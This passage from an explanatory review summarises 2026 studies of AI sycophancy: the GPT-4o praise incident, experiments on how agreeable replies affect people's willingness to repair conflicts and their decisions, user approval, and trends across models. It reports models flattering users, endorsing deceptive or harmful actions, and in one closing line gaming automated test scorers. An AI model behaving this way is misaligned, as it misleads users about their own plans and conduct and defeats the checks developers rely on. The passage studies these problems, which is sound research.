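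It's also hard to say how many people held false beliefs as a result. Users were misled only if they believed the exaggerated praise, as when someone acted on a bad plan because ChatGPT called it brilliant. OpenAI didn't report how many users believed the praise or how many enjoyed it without believing it. Users' reactions probably helped cause the problem, but their complaints also contributed to the remedy by helping to reveal it within days.

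### What agreeable answers do to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured the effects of sycophancy on people. They first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. In every post, the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of cases on average. They also endorsed 47% of a set of actions involving deception, illegality or other harm.

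The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 participants described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a model over eight turns.

| Experiment | Feeling "in the right", sycophantic compared with non-sycophantic replies | Willingness to repair the relationship |
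|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's warmth | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, varying whether the reply seemed to come from a person or an AI | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live conversation | +25% | −10% |

The effects were much smaller in the live conversations, which are the closest to ordinary use. Neither a warm style nor telling people that the reply came from an AI made a significant difference to either result. The effects were stronger among people who thought the adviser was objective. These people seem to have taken agreement as an independent opinion, so the finding fits the idea that the answers misled them better than the idea that they simply enjoyed flattery.

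According to an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the researchers told the sycophantic model in the live conversations to respond like someone who sees the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". Cheng and colleagues report that the resulting model endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did, even though the instruction sounds extreme. A bigger limitation is that everyone in the live experiment used a chatbot, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the sycophantic model making people more stubborn and how much came from the other model making them more willing to apologise.

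### Why another study found better decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning, or made the decision without talking to an AI.

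The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it moved people away from that leaning. Without a conversation, people who leaned in opposite directions were on average 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. It also made people's answers more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected a sycophantic chatbot to push people further apart.

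The likely reason is that an agreeable answer can still contain useful information. If 38% of a chatbot's points go against the user's view, some may be new to the user. The more sycophantic version made 77% of its points in the user's favour and narrowed the gap by only 0.03, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. If Conlon and Schwardmann had compared their two chatbots only with each other, as Cheng and colleagues did, they would have found that more sycophancy pushed people's choices apart by about 0.18 standard deviations (0.22 minus 0.03, subtracted before rounding). That result would have looked harmful, even though neither chatbot left people further apart than having no conversation. Both studies found that added sycophancy strengthens the view people start with. They differ on whether an ordinary chatbot is worse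 than no conversation, which only Conlon and Schwardmann tested.

The subject matter probably contributes as well, because people have far less pride invested in how many hours to spend training two imaginary horses, one of the 30 decisions, than in whether they treated a friend badly. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could do more harm on questions that involve people's identity or ego. The outcomes also differ, since their study recorded choices, most with real money at stake, while Cheng and colleagues asked people what they intended to do.

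### Whether users reward more flattery

The effect on training depends on what users approve of, and the results on this also look contradictory. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality, trusted the models more and were keener to use them again. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated their more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on a five-point scale.

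Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, help to explain this because they tested a wider range. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions. One put accuracy ahead of agreement, one left the model's normal behaviour unchanged, one made it mildly sycophantic, and one made it strongly sycophantic. When a user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the normal version and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one.

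In conversations about policy, 200 participants rated the accuracy-first version lowest. Its average for satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the normal version, and people also found it less respectful and less trustworthy. But they didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the normal one. Put together, the three studies give a fairly consistent picture:

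| Study | Versions compared | Which one people preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Non-sycophantic and sycophantic | Sycophantic |
| Naveed and Fain | Accuracy-first and normal | Normal |
| Naveed and Fain | Normal and more sycophantic | No clear difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Normal and more sycophantic | Normal, by a little |

Since Cheng and colleagues' sycophantic model was about as agreeable as commercial ones, approval seems to rise with sycophancy up to the level that is now normal, then level off. If so, training on users' reactions would make today's sycophancy hard to remove but wouldn't keep adding more. The trial of the GPT-4o update seems to be an exception, because users liked a model that was more sycophantic than usual. They may have liked its other improvements, though, and an average can hide a minority who want much more flattery.

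Naveed and Fain can't say whether people disliked disagreement itself or the way the accuracy-first version expressed it, because the instructions changed both. If tone is the problem, developers can teach a model to disagree more kindly, but that won't close the gap in approval if people dislike being contradicted at all. The study also measured accuracy and approval in separate tasks, so it doesn't show that anyone preferred an answer they could have recognised as wrong. In a second experiment, 198 people revised emails with the model's help, and the quality of the final emails was about the same for all four versions.

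### Whether newer models are more sycophantic

If users' reactions were steadily making assistants more agreeable, newer models should be more sycophantic than older ones. Conlon and Schwardmann checked this by sending the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more reasons for the user's leaning than against it. The earliest few models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but the upward trend since 2024 is small and could easily be chance (p = 0.136). Even if the trend is real, models would take about ten years at that rate to become as sycophantic as the study's more sycophantic chatbot.

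This is good evidence against a rapid rise, at least in the one-sidedness of advice about everyday economic decisions. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of sycophancy. The test used only a model's first reply, so it couldn't detect a tendency to back down when a user objects. The test also can't separate the effect of training on users' reactions from the effects of everything else that changed between releases. For example, users' ratings may push sycophancy up while developers' work after April 2025 brings it down, and the two effects could cancel out.

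Other measurements from 2026 show how much results depend on the test. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, counted praise as excessive only if it went beyond what the user's work and expected ability deserved, so the same praise for a simple sum could suit a five-year-old but be excessive for an engineer. They found excessive praise in 15.1% of responses from GPT-5.4, 12.0% from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. On moral questions, the rates were 53.9%, 41.9% and 67.7%, respectively. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in only 0.3% of its responses about chemistry, so a developer could report a very low or very high rate for the same model by choosing the subject.

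*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) instead measured how much more often a model gives an answer when the user hints at it than when the user hints at the opposite. A score of 0 means the hint makes no difference, and a score of 1 means the model gives the answer ten times as often. When judging who was at fault in a conflict, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.13, or about 1.3 times as often, and Mistral Large 3 scored 0.52, or about 3.3 times. When choosing the better of two written answers, Mistral Large 3 scored 1.35, or about 22 times. On debate questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 was slightly less likely to give an answer when the user hinted at it.

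These three numbers can't be converted into one another, because one counts undeserved compliments, another counts one-sided reasons, and the third compares answers to opposite hints. A company that reports sycophancy or deception in its own models also has to choose the subject, wording and scoring of its test. Its figures can show whether its models are improving on that test, but they can't be used to compare it with a company that uses a different one.

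Developers also use automatic scorers, such as programs that check whether code passes its tests. A system that games one of these hasn't fooled a person, so such cases can't be used to judge forecasts about human raters.
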